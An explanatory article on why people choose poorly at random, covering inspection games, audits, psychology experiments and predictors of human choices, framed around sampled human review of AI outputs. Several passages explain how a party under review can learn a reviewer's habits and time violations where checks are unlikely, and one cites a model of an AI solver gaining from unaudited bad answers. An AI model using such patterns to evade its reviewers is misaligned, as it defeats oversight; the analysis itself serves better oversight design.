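# People as poor randomizers: patrols, spot checks, audits and the human review of AI outputs

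## Why an overseer needs chance

Most oversight works by sampling. Tax offices audit a small share of returns, guards cannot stand at every gate, and companies that use AI models read only some of what the models produce. A reviewer with time to check one item in ten has to decide which one, and often she just picks. But people are bad at choosing randomly. For example, they tend to switch between options more often than coin flips would, which psychologists call alternation bias. Those under review may be able to learn a reviewer's habits and work out when it is safe to break a rule.

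*Random selection* means choosing items by a chance process with known probabilities, such as dice or a random number generator. The *review rate* is the share of items that the reviewer checks, here 10%. Selections are *independent* when earlier ones give no information about later ones. A selection is *predictable* to the extent that someone who knows the reviewer's rule, her past choices or the items themselves can tell which items she is more likely than usual to check.

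Suppose a hundred invoices arrive in order and the reviewer wants to check ten. If she checks numbers 10, 20, 30 and so on, she checks exactly ten, but a clerk who knows the rule can predict every check. She could instead roll a ten-sided die once to find a starting point, say 4, and then check 4, 14, 24 and so on. This is random selection, because each invoice had a one-in-ten chance before the roll, but a clerk who sees her check numbers 4 and 14 can work out the other eight. To keep the clerk from learning anything by watching, she has to roll the die again for every invoice and check the invoice whenever the die shows a zero.

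*Statistical Tests for RNGs* (Sinha Roy, 2022) gives the US standards agency NIST's definition of a random bit sequence as the result of flipping a fair coin, with each flip independent of the others. The reviewer's die is in effect a coin weighted nine to one, and the independence of its rolls protects her. The drawback is an uneven workload, since a hundred rolls will usually bring between four and sixteen checks.

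### The inspection game

Game theorists call this kind of problem an *inspection game*, a model in which an overseer decides whether to check and the other party decides whether to break a rule. The first serious models came out of arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) separates such problems from quality control, where no adversary acts strategically. Checking every tenth item usually gives a good enough sample of a machine's faults, because the faults don't depend on which items are checked, but a person who knows the pattern can comply on every tenth item and break the rules on the others.

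In the simplest version a violator gains g if nobody checks and loses L if a check catches him. When the probability of a check is p, he can expect

(1 − p)g − pL,

which is zero or less once p is at least g/(g + L). Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a state that might break a disarmament treaty. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, it comes to 1/10. At exactly that figure the violator is indifferent, so a careful overseer would go slightly above it, but roughly speaking the reviewer's 10% is enough, provided that every item really faces a 10% chance.

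Suppose a clerk gains 1 from a violation that goes unreviewed and loses 9 from one that is reviewed. If he knows that the reviewer checks every tenth invoice, he will comply on that one and violate on the other nine, where he risks nothing. Over a hundred invoices he gains 90. If each invoice instead had an independent 10% chance of review, the average review rate would be the same but his expected gain would be zero. The reviewer also checks the tenth invoice more often than necessary, since a 10% chance of review would have protected it as well as certainty did.

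Fixed choices are not stable either. If the other party always behaves, the overseer would rather skip the effort of checking; if she never checks, he would rather cheat; and if he cheats, she wants to check again. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that these circular preferences lead both sides to a *mixed strategy*, a plan that gives each possible action a probability and leaves the choice to chance.

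Avenhaus applied the model to ticket inspections on public transport in Munich, where the city treasurer had complained in 1997 that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. A passenger who dodges the fare saves it if no inspector comes and pays the fine if one does, so he is indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, inspectors would need to check one passenger in twenty. Munich's actual figures were close to the formula. According to the model, the fines should then also have covered the cost of the inspections, but they did not. Avenhaus suggests one reason is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. He did not measure how often this happened, but if he is right, habitual dodgers, whom the city most wanted to catch, faced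 a lower chance of inspection than the roughly correct overall rate.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a pair of AI systems, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that may check the answers. At equilibrium, the probability of an audit is the solver's extra gain from a bad answer, divided by the difference in reward between passing an audit and failing one. The solver need not reason about its odds, because Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely. A heavier penalty reduces the amount of auditing at equilibrium, but how often the solver misbehaves there depends on what the auditor itself gains and loses. An overseer who raises the penalty and then audits less may end up with as many violations as before.

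All of this assumes that a check finds whatever is wrong. A reviewer who misses half of the violations in the items she checks has to check twice as many items to have the same deterrent effect.

### Repeated violations and limited visits

Low review rates work better against repeated violations than against single ones. If each of k violations faces an independent check with probability p, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − p)^k. At a 10% rate, a single violation escapes 90% of the time, but the chance that every violation escapes falls to about 12% for twenty violations and below 1% for forty-four. An overseer worried about one very large theft has to rely on the penalty or on a higher review rate for the items where such a theft could happen.

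The formula fails when the violator can foresee the checks. If every tenth invoice is checked, a clerk who knows the rule can put all twenty violations on invoices that won't be checked and be certain to escape. A clerk who doesn't know the rule and scatters twenty violations at random over two hundred invoices will escape about 11% of the time, almost exactly as often as if the checks were chosen by dice.

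A fixed budget of checks creates a subtler problem, because the other party can count the checks as they happen. In Dresher's game, as von Stengel describes it, the inspector has fewer visits than there are periods, and the violator sees each visit. Suppose there are ten days and one visit, with the same gain of 1 and loss of 9. If the inspector is equally likely to visit on any day, the violator can wait for her visit and cheat the next day. This fails only if she comes on the last day, so it earns him 0.9 on average. In von Stengel's solution, she visits on each of the first nine days with probability 1/19 and on the last day with probability 10/19. The violator still gains 9/19 on average, or about 0.47.

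If she had rolled a ten-sided die every morning instead, his expected gain from a violation would have been zero on any day, whatever he had seen. But she would have made no visits in about a third of ten-day periods, and two or more in about a quarter. Managers who insist on a fixed quota give up some deterrence for a steady workload, at least when the other party can see the inspections. Avenhaus and Krieger therefore sort their models by whether inspections are observable, like site visits, or unobservable, as remote surveillance may be.

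In Dresher's model, the inspector and the violator have exactly opposed interests. In Maschler's 1966 version, which von Stengel extends, a caught violation is a loss for the inspector too, because it means the inspections failed to deter. Maschler also let the inspector commit to her mixed strategy in advance, and the would-be violator then obeys the rules as long as she has inspections left.

Some predictability may help an overseer. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) describes a town of 100 people. Fifty are honest whatever the police do, and the other fifty will break the law unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, which deters none of the would-be offenders, so the crime rate is 50%. If they announce that they will check only the 50 brown-eyed citizens,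 the crime rate falls to 25%, even though eye colour has nothing to do with crime.

The example depends on two conditions. The police are too few to reach the threshold for everyone, so an even spread wastes their effort, and citizens cannot change their eye colour. Eeckhout and colleagues state the second condition, but reviewers of invoices or AI outputs can rely on it less than on the first. A clerk who learns which invoices are under scrutiny can usually move the fraud to another one. When violators can do this, concentrating checks on an announced group mostly shows them where checks are less likely.

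### Estimating, deterring and finding the worst

Overseers sample for different purposes, and chance is more useful for some than for others. To *estimate an error rate*, they need to know each item's probability of being sampled so that they can generalize from the sample to the whole. To *deter cheating*, they need each item on which someone might cheat to have a high enough chance of being checked, and the other party must be unable to tell which items will be skipped. To *find the worst cases*, they should look where they expect trouble, and an experienced reviewer or a good risk score can easily do better than random selection.

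Most tax offices audit the returns they think are most likely to be wrong, according to the OECD's *Gestion du risque d'indiscipline fiscale* (2004), a note based on replies from fourteen national tax authorities. In a random audit programme, every return has the same chance of being chosen, whatever the office thinks of the taxpayer. The authorities most often used the results of random audits to test their existing risk scores, and some also listed general deterrence as a use. Their complaints included having to use scarce staff to examine people who had hidden little or nothing.

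Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. They took the agency's random tax audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the results were already known, and compared methods of choosing 600 returns a year from them. Random selection found $12.7 million in under-reported tax. Choosing the returns with the highest predicted adjustments found $43.6 million. It also troubled fewer honest taxpayers, with 36.5% of audits leading to no real change, compared with 53.1% for random selection. But its estimates of average under-reporting across all returns were off by 16.4% on average, compared with 1.5% for the random sample.

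An overseer can avoid much of the conflict by giving riskier items a higher chance of being checked instead of a guaranteed check. The chances can be unequal as long as they are known, because the estimate can then be corrected for them. Henderson and colleagues designed a method that does this, counting a return with a one-in-five chance of selection as five returns. It found $41.5 million with an average error of 0.4%, although its estimates varied about twice as much from run to run as those from a plain random sample.

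The study used old returns, so taxpayers could not react to a change in method, and it cannot show how any of the methods would affect evasion. Its result also does not justify relying on judgement alone, because the main risk score the IRS uses to find the worst returns is built from earlier random audits.

### How selection becomes foreseeable

Inspections are easiest to predict when they follow a fixed calendar. If the inspector comes on the first Monday of the month, everyone on the site knows when to tidy up. Checking every tenth item is predictable in the same way, because people can count the items.

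A violator has to watch for longer to spot a pattern in the sequence of checks. Suppose a reviewer who chooses by hand checks 10% of items but never two in a row, because that would not feel random to her. The item right after a check then has no chance of being checked, and each of the rest has a chance of about 11%. A violator who waits for a check and acts on the very next item can do so once in every ten items on average, and she will never catch him. If she has used up a quota of checks, he has the same opening for longer.

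Visible features of the items can also attract or repel the checker. She may choose large sums and unfamiliar names and pass over long, dull or technical items. If she checks 10% of the invoices and picks them all from the largest fifth, each invoice in that fifth has a 50% chance of being checked and the rest have none. A violator then needs to know only her preferences, not her next choice, and he may be able to shape the items so that she passes over them, for example by splitting one large false invoice into several small ones. Dresher warned of this danger in 1962, writing that the other side may tamper with the population from which an inspector draws her sample.

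## People asked to produce random sequences

Psychologists have long studied how people imitate chance, using tasks much simpler than choosing invoices. They ask someone to call out heads or tails as if tossing a fair coin, or to name digits as if drawing numbered slips from a hat and replacing each one. A metronome or flashing dot often sets the pace, and the participant gets no feedback. The researchers then compare the sequence with what a real coin or hat would produce.

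Wagenaar (1972), in *Sequential Response Bias*, reviewed 15 of these experiments. They used between two and 26 options, and no two differed in only one respect, so their details are hard to compare. But all except one found systematic departures from chance, and most found too much switching. In the exception, participants stamped an X or an O on cards. Wagenaar suspected that the stamp already in a person's hand encouraged repetition, which would have cancelled out the usual tendency to switch.

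### Scoring a sequence

A person imitating coin flips might call H T H H T H T T H T. Heads and tails come up five times each, but the caller switches between them on seven of the nine steps, while a fair coin would typically switch on four or five. Ten calls are weak evidence of a bias, because a fair coin switches at least seven times in nine steps about 9% of the time. If the caller kept up the same rate for a hundred calls, chance would no longer be a believable explanation.

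Researchers have several ways of scoring longer sequences, and some of them apply only to digits or other ordered options.

| Measure | Example | What chance would give |
|---|---|---|
| *Alternation rate*: how often the caller switches | H T H H T H T T H T has 7 switches in 9 steps | Half of all steps, for a coin |
| *Pair frequencies*: how often each pair of neighbouring calls occurs | The same ten calls contain HT four times, TH three times, and HH and TT once each | All four pairs about equally often |
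| *Repetitions*: how often a call matches the one before | 4 7 7 2 has 1 repetition in 3 steps | One step in nine, for the digits 1 to 9 |
| *Turning points*: how often a rise gives way to a fall, or a fall to a rise | 1 4 2 turns at the 4, but 1 2 4 has no turn | About two-thirds of the possible places, if repetitions are rare |
| *Coupon score*: how many calls it takes to use every option | With the digits 1 to 3, the calls 2 3 1 1 3 3 2 complete one set after three calls and another after four more | 5.5 calls for three digits, about 25 for nine |
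| *Conditional entropy*: how uncertain the next call is to someone who knows the previous ones | H T H T H T H T leaves no uncertainty after the first call, so it scores 0 bits | 1 bit, for a coin |

A low coupon score is a sign of *cycling*, the habit of working through all the options before returning to any of them.

Entropy scores can stay high even when a sequence is usefully predictable. If someone switches on 61% of steps and has no other habit, the conditional entropy is about 0.965 bits out of a possible 1, but an observer who always bets on a switch will be right 61% of the time.

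No score can prove that a sequence is random. Wagenaar gives the example of a person who recites the alphabet over and over. Every letter comes up equally often, so counting single letters reveals no problem, but counting pairs exposes the pattern. Guseva, Bogler and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction effects on randomness in sequence generation*, point out that someone who had memorized the digits of pi could base every choice on them, which would be very hard to detect. An overseer's past selections could therefore pass the usual tests and still be entirely predictable to anyone who knew her rule.

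### Switching, cycling and balancing

In Wagenaar's first experiment, eight students tried to press buttons at random on panels with two, three, four, six or eight buttons. They worked at four speeds, from two presses a second to one every four seconds, and made 16,960 presses in all. The main result was alternation bias. With two buttons, the students made 1,049 isolated presses, with a different button before and after, where chance would give 864. With three buttons, they made 2,002 instead of 1,522. Longer runs of the same button were mostly too rare, although with two buttons runs of four were slightly too common.

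The students also tended to cycle through the buttons, and to even out their use of them within about seven presses, however many buttons there were. A random process evens out only over much longer stretches. The bias grew with the number of buttons but did not change with speed. For the two-button sequences, Wagenaar estimated that someone who knew the last six presses could predict the next one correctly 61% of the time.

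Another of his experiments is relevant to reviewers who choose from a list. Nine people called out letters from a set of 25, at one letter per second or one every four seconds. When they had to keep the alphabet in their heads, they often called letters in alphabetical order, such as A and then B, especially at the faster speed. When they could see all the letters on a card, they called such pairs at nearly the chance rate, but they were still reluctant to call the same letter twice in a row.

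Much larger samples show the same habits. Angelike and Musch (2025), in *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, analysed sequences from 830 adults, who each clicked 200 digits on a keypad numbered 1 to 9. Participants took 16 clicks on average to use every digit, compared with about 25 when the researchers randomly shuffled the same digits. This measure, called the coupon score, was enough on its own to tell the human sequences from the shuffled ones about 96% of the time.

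### A wrong idea of chance

Perhaps people produce poor random sequences because they don't know what random sequences look like. Many gamblers believe that a run of heads makes tails more likely, which is called the gambler's fallacy. People also generally see repeated numbers as less random than alternating ones, according to Falk and Konold (1997) and other researchers cited by Angelike and Musch. Someone with this belief would avoid repetition.

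A mistaken idea of randomness seems to be only part of the reason people produce poor random sequences. Wagenaar tested 110 people to see whether those with the most distorted idea also produced the most distorted sequences. On average they mistook sequences with too much switching for random ones, but the link between a person's judgements and the sequences they produced was weak. It was also limited to the simplest effect, the influence of one choice on the next. When Wagenaar trained people out of their mistaken idea, only this effect changed. Teaching a reviewer that random sequences often contain repeats might therefore make her more willing to check two items in a row, but it probably wouldn't stop her from balancing her choices over longer stretches.

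### Limited memory

Researchers have attributed people's failure to produce random sequences both to too little memory and to memory itself. The psychologist Tune argued in 1964 that people need to keep track of their earlier choices but cannot remember enough of them. Baddeley replied that in a system with no memory, no choice could depend on an earlier one, so memory must be what makes the sequences less random.

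Wagenaar's results fit a mixture of these views. He interrupted five people 28 times during sequences of 1,500 presses and asked them to write down their most recent choices. They could recall seven at most, and participants balanced their presses over about the same length. He thought that people try to use each option equally often but can do so only within the choices they remember. If so, better records would not make their choices more random. Wagenaar concluded that letting people see their earlier presses made it easier to balance their choices strictly. A reviewer who consults a log of her past checks may balance her choices in the same way.

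Kareev (1992), in *Not That Bad After All*, developed the idea in an experiment with 398 people from three age groups. He proposed that people try to produce a *typical* sequence within the limits of short-term memory, and that they switch too often as a by-product. For someone who can remember four tosses, the most typical sequence has two heads and two tails, which can come in six orders: HHTT, HTHT, HTTH, THHT, THTH and TTHH. These contain 18 steps, of which 12 are switches. Someone who always produces two of each will therefore switch on 67% of the steps within each group of four, even with no preference for switching. With groups of ten the figure falls to 56%.

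If Kareev is right, people with larger memories should work with longer stretches. He estimated the length of the stretches his participants used and found that it correlated strongly with age, as he expected from the way short-term memory changes with age. This supports his explanation, although many other abilities change with age too.

### Habits and drifting

People very often call neighbouring digits, such as 3 and then 4, and memory does not explain why. Counting is a well-practised habit, and several theories treat randomness as an effort to suppress such habits. In Baddeley's version, a person applies a simple learned rule, or *schema*, such as "add one", monitors how random the results look, and switches to another rule when a pattern becomes obvious. The sequence becomes less random when the person switches too rarely or monitors the results badly. Jahanshahi and colleagues have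 a similar theory, in which a person suppresses the strongest associations between items.

In *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) propose instead that people produce each item by taking a small step from the previous one, which they call *local sampling*. Suppose someone is naming people's heights at random and has just said 175 cm. He next thinks of a nearby height, say 178 cm. If that height is common enough, he says it; otherwise he may stay at 175. *Momentum* means he partly keeps the direction of his last step, so after 175 and 178 he is more likely to go on to 181 than back to 174.

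The researchers designed two experiments to separate this theory from the theories about habit. People who only try to be unpredictable should spread their choices evenly, whereas local samplers should be able to follow an uneven distribution, naming common heights more often than rare ones. Local samplers should also show the usual biases with unfamiliar items, for which they have no habits to suppress.

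In the first experiment, 20 people named heights aloud for two five-minute periods. In one, they imagined that every height was equally common, and in the other they followed the real distribution of heights in Britain. Most produced a more bell-shaped spread of heights when following the real distribution, as local sampling predicts. The participants also showed the familiar biases when their sequences were compared with shuffled versions of the same heights. Repetitions made up 1.5% of steps instead of 4.3%, and steps to an adjacent height made up 22% instead of 7%. The participants changed direction on 47% of steps instead of 65%.

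In the second, 40 people learned seven meaningless syllables, arranged either in a row or in a small grid, and called them out at random. Repetitions made up 4% of steps, whereas shuffling would have given 15%. People who had learned the row also favoured neighbouring syllables and kept moving in the same direction. Those who had learned the grid did not favour neighbours, and near its centre they changed direction as often as chance would predict. The syllables had no familiar order before the experiment, but people may have picked up a habit of moving between neighbours during training, which allowed no other moves.

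Castillo and colleagues then compared computer models of the rival theories. Local sampling best explained the responses of 14 of the 20 people when all heights were supposed to be equally common, and of 15 when heights followed the real distribution. For the row of syllables, a schema model best explained the responses of 19 of the 20. The researchers think this comparison favors the schema model, because it assumes that people can form habits in a few minutes.

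In most conditions, the local sampling models also produced more repetitions than people did. Castillo and colleagues suggest that people may also discard some repetitions. Their theory is therefore better at explaining why people move through neighbouring options than why they avoid the one they have just used. The avoidance matters more for an overseer, because the other party can infer that another check is less likely soon after the last one.

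### Measuring several biases at once

These biases can be measured without settling what causes them. Angelike and Musch adapted a model by Yousif and colleagues in which each digit has a weight, and its probability of coming next is its weight divided by the total for all nine digits. The weight is

exp(εr + δd + β log₂ g).

Here r is 1 for the digit just used and 0 for the others, d is the digit's distance on the keypad from the one just used, and g is the number of clicks since the digit was last used, counting the latest click as 1. The numbers ε, δ and β measure a person's biases in repetition, distance and cycling. Someone who chose perfectly at random would have zero for all three.

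On average, people avoided repeating digits (repetition, −0.41), preferred nearby ones (distance, −0.32) and strongly favoured those they had not used for a while (cycling, 0.77). With a cycling value of 0.77, a digit's weight slightly more than doubles whenever the time since its last use doubles.

Cycling accounted for most of the model's improvement over guessing. The model predicted the next digit correctly 26% of the time with cycling included and 16% without it, compared with 11% for pure guessing. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy a little, because the researchers tested it on the same sequences they had used to fit it. People also varied a good deal, and once the model allowed for cycling, some of them repeated digits more often than chance.

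Coupon scores hardly distinguished the model's sequences from people's. The model was worse at reproducing people's habit of reusing particular groups of three digits. An observer who studied one person for long enough might therefore learn more than these three numbers show.

### The case for human performance

Kareev concluded that people understand randomness better than earlier researchers had believed. Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017) argue similarly in *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception* that people experience chance only for a limited time and through a short moving window of memory, and that what they see differs from the long-run averages in textbooks.

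In 20 tosses of a fair coin, the patterns HHHH and HHHT each occur 1.06 times on average. But HHHH is absent from about 53% of such sequences, and HHHT from only about 25%. The averages are still equal because HHHH comes in clusters: six heads in a row contain it three times, while copies of HHHT can't overlap. Someone who watches a coin for a short time is therefore more likely to see HHHT at least once, and has some reason to think of HHHH as unusual.

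Warren and colleagues had 12 students watch 600 random digits, all ones and zeros, and then produce 600 of their own in blocks of 20. The researchers counted how many blocks contained each possible four-digit pattern. The counts were very close to those of a random process, with a correlation of 0.97. A second experiment gave similar results with 72 people, who produced sequences both before and after watching random ones. The sequences they produced afterwards were slightly closer to chance.

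This resemblance is an achievement, and it makes "people are bad at randomness" too simple a summary. But it weakened for patterns longer than five, and four identical digits in a row still came up only about 0.7 times per block instead of 1.06. Warren and colleagues accept that people depart from ideal randomness, but they object to treating the departure as merely a failing when it reflects what people can observe.

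A departure from randomness matters to an overseer whatever its cause. Warren and colleagues also fitted a model in which people are equally likely to choose either option until they have made the same choice three times in a row. Before watching random sequences, people switched after such a run about 76% of the time, and afterwards about 62% of the time. Someone who bet on a switch after three identical choices would win at those rates.

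By a rough calculation from these figures, he would need to see about 80 choices to distinguish the habit from chance at the higher rate, and a little over 300 at the lower one. An overseer's habit can therefore go unnoticed in a block of 20 choices but be detectable in the few hundred she makes in a year.

### The effect of instructions

How closely people imitate chance also depends on what the experimenter tells them to do. Guseva and colleagues asked 388 people to choose between heads and tails 1,000 times. They gave each person one of five instructions: to choose "randomly", to choose freely, to simulate a coin toss in the head, to be so irregular that someone looking at the choices could see no pattern, or to say which of two coins looked darker (the coins were identical).

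People told to choose randomly repeated themselves too much on average, rather than alternating too often. Their runs averaged 3.04 choices, compared with 2.00 in computer-generated sequences. Individuals differed greatly, so a minority who stayed on one side for long stretches may account for much of this. People who imagined a coin toss had runs averaging 1.88, slightly shorter than chance would give. An observer therefore cannot assume that a particular overseer switches too often, and may have to watch her first.

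With the best instructions, people came fairly close to the randomness of a coin. The median conditional entropy was 0.94 bits for people told to be irregular, 0.92 for those who imagined a coin, 0.84 for those told to choose randomly, and 0.75 for those told to choose freely. A fair coin would score about 0.97, because estimates from blocks of 200 choices come out slightly low. Guseva and colleagues suggest that the instruction to be irregular may have worked well because it makes people think of an observer looking for patterns. They also cite earlier evidence that people randomize better in competitive games. But their entropy score is based on only the last three choices, so it could miss the kind of balancing over longer stretches that Wagenaar found.

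A manager who must rely on human choice could reasonably use the better instructions. But these results are for typical participants, and an overseer has to worry about how predictable a particular reviewer is.

### From digits to real items

Choosing what to review differs from these tasks, partly because invoices are not interchangeable the way heads and tails are. Experiments with digits therefore cannot show which invoices a reviewer favours. Most of the experiments also give every option the same chance, whereas someone who reviews 10% of items has to skip far more often than she checks. Castillo and colleagues' experiment with heights, which comes closest to this situation, suggests that people can follow an uneven distribution fairly well but still put their choices in a poor order.

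The time between choices may matter too. Wagenaar found no effect of speed between half a second and four seconds per press, but a reviewer may make only one choice a day. She may forget her recent choices, which could weaken the bias, or she may look them up and balance them more carefully than any participant could.

The experiments do not establish that inspectors choose sites the way participants choose digits, but the possible effect is easy to calculate. Suppose an inspector visits one of nine offices each week and has the average biases that Angelike and Musch measured, leaving out distance. Suppose also that she has visited each office once in the past nine weeks. The office she visited last week then has about a 1% chance of being next, and the one that has waited longest has about a 21% chance. A fair draw would give every office 11%. With the clerk's gain of 1 and loss of 9, the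 threshold is 10%. The fair draw would therefore protect all nine offices, but the inspector's own choices would leave the four she visited most recently below the threshold.

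## How well a person's next choice can be predicted

A pattern in someone's choices helps an opponent only if the opponent can use it to guess those choices correctly more often. Against a fair coin, every method of guessing is right half the time in the long run. If a program correctly guesses a person's choices between two options 60% of the time, the extra ten percentage points come from the person's habits. Engineers and researchers have been building such programs since the 1950s. Most of them count what a person has done before and need no theory of why people switch too often.

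### Counting what came next

The simplest predictor counts what a person chose after each short sequence of choices. In the previous section's ten calls, H T H H T H T T H T, the last two are H and then T. That pair came up three times earlier, followed twice by H and once by T, so the predictor guesses H. It could also use only the latest call, or the latest three.

| Latest calls used | What followed them earlier | Prediction |
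|---|---|---|
| T | Heads three times, tails once | Heads |
| H T | Heads twice, tails once | Heads |
| T H T | Tails once | Tails |

Longer runs can reveal subtler habits, but each one comes up less often. There are eight possible runs of three calls, so each occurs about 12 times in a hundred calls. There are 128 possible runs of seven, and about half of them don't occur at all in a hundred calls. The prediction of tails in the table rests on one earlier occurrence, which could easily be a coincidence. A fair test therefore scores a predictor only on calls it has not yet counted.

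### The Bell Labs machines

In *matching pennies*, two players secretly choose heads or tails and then show their choices. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. An opponent who learns a player's habits can use them to win.

David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs, the research arm of the US telephone company AT&T, built a machine to play this game against people. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (Hagelbarger, 1956) presented it as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment. He thought such computers might be valuable to an industry serving many people with changing needs.

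*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains that the machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last play. For each situation it kept a count of whether repeating or changing would have won. The count could not go above 3 or below −3, so old habits did not outweigh recent ones for long. If the machine had won its last two plays in a situation, it followed the count. If it had won one of them, it followed the count three times out of four, and if it had lost both, it chose at random.

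Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version with about half as many relays, the electrical switches that served as memory. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes his memo about it. Shannon's eight situations described the human player instead of the machine. In one, the player loses, changes his choice and then wins. If he had reacted the same way the last two times this happened, the machine predicted that he would do so again. Otherwise it chose at random.

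Until it detected a habit, the machine played at random and so broke even on average. A clerk who wants to learn a reviewer's habits can similarly avoid losses by obeying the rules while he watches. Both machines could also detect reactions to winning and losing, which a count of heads and tails alone would miss. A reviewer might have similar reactions, such as going back to a department where she has just found an error.

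Bell Labs engineers connected the two machines and let them play each other several thousand times. Shannon's won by a ratio of about 55 to 45. Such a small advantage is hard to see in a short contest, because a fair coin gives 55 or more heads in 100 tosses about 18% of the time. When Breazu and colleagues simulated ten games between the machines, Hagelbarger's was ahead in three after 50 plays. After 200 plays, Shannon's was ahead in all ten, with an average score of about 113 to 87.

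Their own program searches the whole game for the longest recent pattern that has occurred before. It beat both older machines by similar margins. It usually beat people too, but there were too few games against people for the scores to be published.

### The BIG Bell Test

A physics project later collected human choices on a far larger scale. A *Bell test* checks whether particles have definite properties before anyone measures them and whether influences can travel faster than light. The choice of measurements must be independent of any hidden properties of the particles. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (Abellán, Acín and colleagues, 2018) used people instead of physical devices to make these choices. About 100,000 volunteers typed more than 97 million zeros and ones into an online game, which sent them to 12 laboratories.

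Players scored better when the game's prediction engine failed to predict their choices. The engine took a player's last one, two and three choices, counted what the player had typed after each of those sequences before, and used the count that most strongly favored one option. In the ten calls in the table, heads had followed T 75% of the time and H T 67% of the time, but tails had followed T H T 100% of the time. The engine would therefore have predicted tails, even though that 100% came from a single occurrence. Such small counts become less of a problem as the player makes more choices.

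The players chose zero 52% of the time, but 64% of their choices differed from the one before, even though the game rewarded unpredictability. Someone who always bet on a switch would therefore have been right about 64% of the time, without keeping any counts.

The physicists could tolerate these patterns because, for the main purpose of the experiment, the players' choices had to be unconnected with the particles' hidden properties, and this could be true even if each choice depended on the one before. If an inspector chose sites in the same way, people who watched her could use the patterns to guess where she would go next.

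### Accuracy with better predictors

In *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models*, Bocharov, Freedman and colleagues (2020) compared a wide range of predictors. They hoped simulated quantum circuits would predict people's choices better than ordinary programs, but the best of each did about equally well.

In one study, 34 volunteers were asked to type 1,000 zeros and ones "as random as possible", and more than a hundred other sequences came from people playing against a predictor. In each test, a program trained on 100 to 150 consecutive choices by one person and then predicted the next five. The best programs were right about 64% of the time on average. One was a small neural network that used only the last three choices. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each recent choice a weight, did about as well.

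These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried many programs and settings and reported the best. But the typical person in the study was clearly predictable, and an observer could have exploited this without advanced methods.

When the neural network used the last seven choices instead of three, its accuracy fell to about 55% in one comparison, because it was learning coincidences. Most programs did best when they learned from no more than about 150 choices. The researchers thought this was probably because people's habits stayed the same for only about that long. If so, an opponent has to keep watching, because a person's older choices become less useful for predicting the next one.

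A plain counting program did worse than the best methods and was right less than 62% of the time. This may be partly because it guessed each outcome in proportion to its counts. If heads had followed a certain run 70% of the time, the program guessed heads 70% of the time after that run and tails 30%, so on average it would be right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. An opponent with the same counts could do better by always guessing the more common outcome, which in this example would be right 70% of the time.

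For a handful of people, no program predicted their choices better than a coin toss would. Some people can apparently randomize well without a device, at least for a few hundred or a thousand choices. But a manager cannot assume that a particular reviewer is one of them, and testing her would take far more effort than giving her dice.

### How much the theories miss

A program can predict people's choices without explaining them, and theories of human randomness leave out much of what is predictable. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) asked people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to repeatedly produce strings of eight flips that imitated a fair coin. They told participants they would be paid only if a computer could not confidently identify their flips as human. After removing people who often repeated the same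 string, they had 21,975 strings from 471 people.

The task was to estimate the probability that the eighth flip would be heads, given the first seven. The researchers made a table of how often heads followed each of the 128 possible sequences, and treated its accuracy as the best achievable from those seven flips. They measured error as the squared difference between the estimated probability and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25, and the table reduced this to 0.2441. A theory's *completeness* is the share of that reduction it achieves.

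They tested two theories, both of which predict too much switching:

- **Rabin (2002)** treats people as if they were drawing balls from an urn that starts with equal numbers of heads and tails. They don't put the balls back, so each head makes another head less likely until someone refills the urn. This theory was 10% complete.
- **Rabin and Vayanos (2010)** assume that every earlier flip pushes the next one towards the opposite side, and that recent flips usually push harder. This theory was 14% complete.

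These percentages are imprecise because the improvements behind them are about the same size as the statistical uncertainty in the errors. Still, simple counting did much better. A table based only on the number of heads in the first seven flips was 59% complete, and one based on the last four of those flips was 36% complete. An opponent who knew only the textbook theories would miss most of what he could learn from a table of past choices.

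Even the full table gave only a small absolute gain. By a rough calculation from its error, it would guess the eighth flip correctly less than 60% of the time. Bocharov and colleagues' programs did better, at 64%, perhaps because they learned from one person at a time, while the table combines everyone's choices. Fudenberg and colleagues had also removed the most repetitive participants, who were probably among the easiest to predict. The comparison suggests that studying a particular reviewer helps an opponent, but the studies differ in too many ways to show how much.

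### Opponents and feedback

People might choose more randomly when someone is trying to predict them. In *Generation of Random Series in Two-Person Strictly Competitive Games*, Rapoport and Budescu (1992) compared people playing matching pennies with people asked to imitate coin tosses. The players chose more randomly, although many still showed biases. A competitive game gives people a reason to avoid patterns, and they can respond to an opponent without thinking about what a random sequence should look like.

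Bocharov and colleagues found much less benefit. Some participants played against a predictor and saw their winnings rise and fall in dollars, while others typed a sequence without feedback. The two groups' sequences had similar statistical properties. But the researchers do not say they assigned people to the groups at random, so differences between the groups could have hidden a benefit. Players in the BIG Bell Test also had an opponent and a score, and they still switched on 64% of steps.

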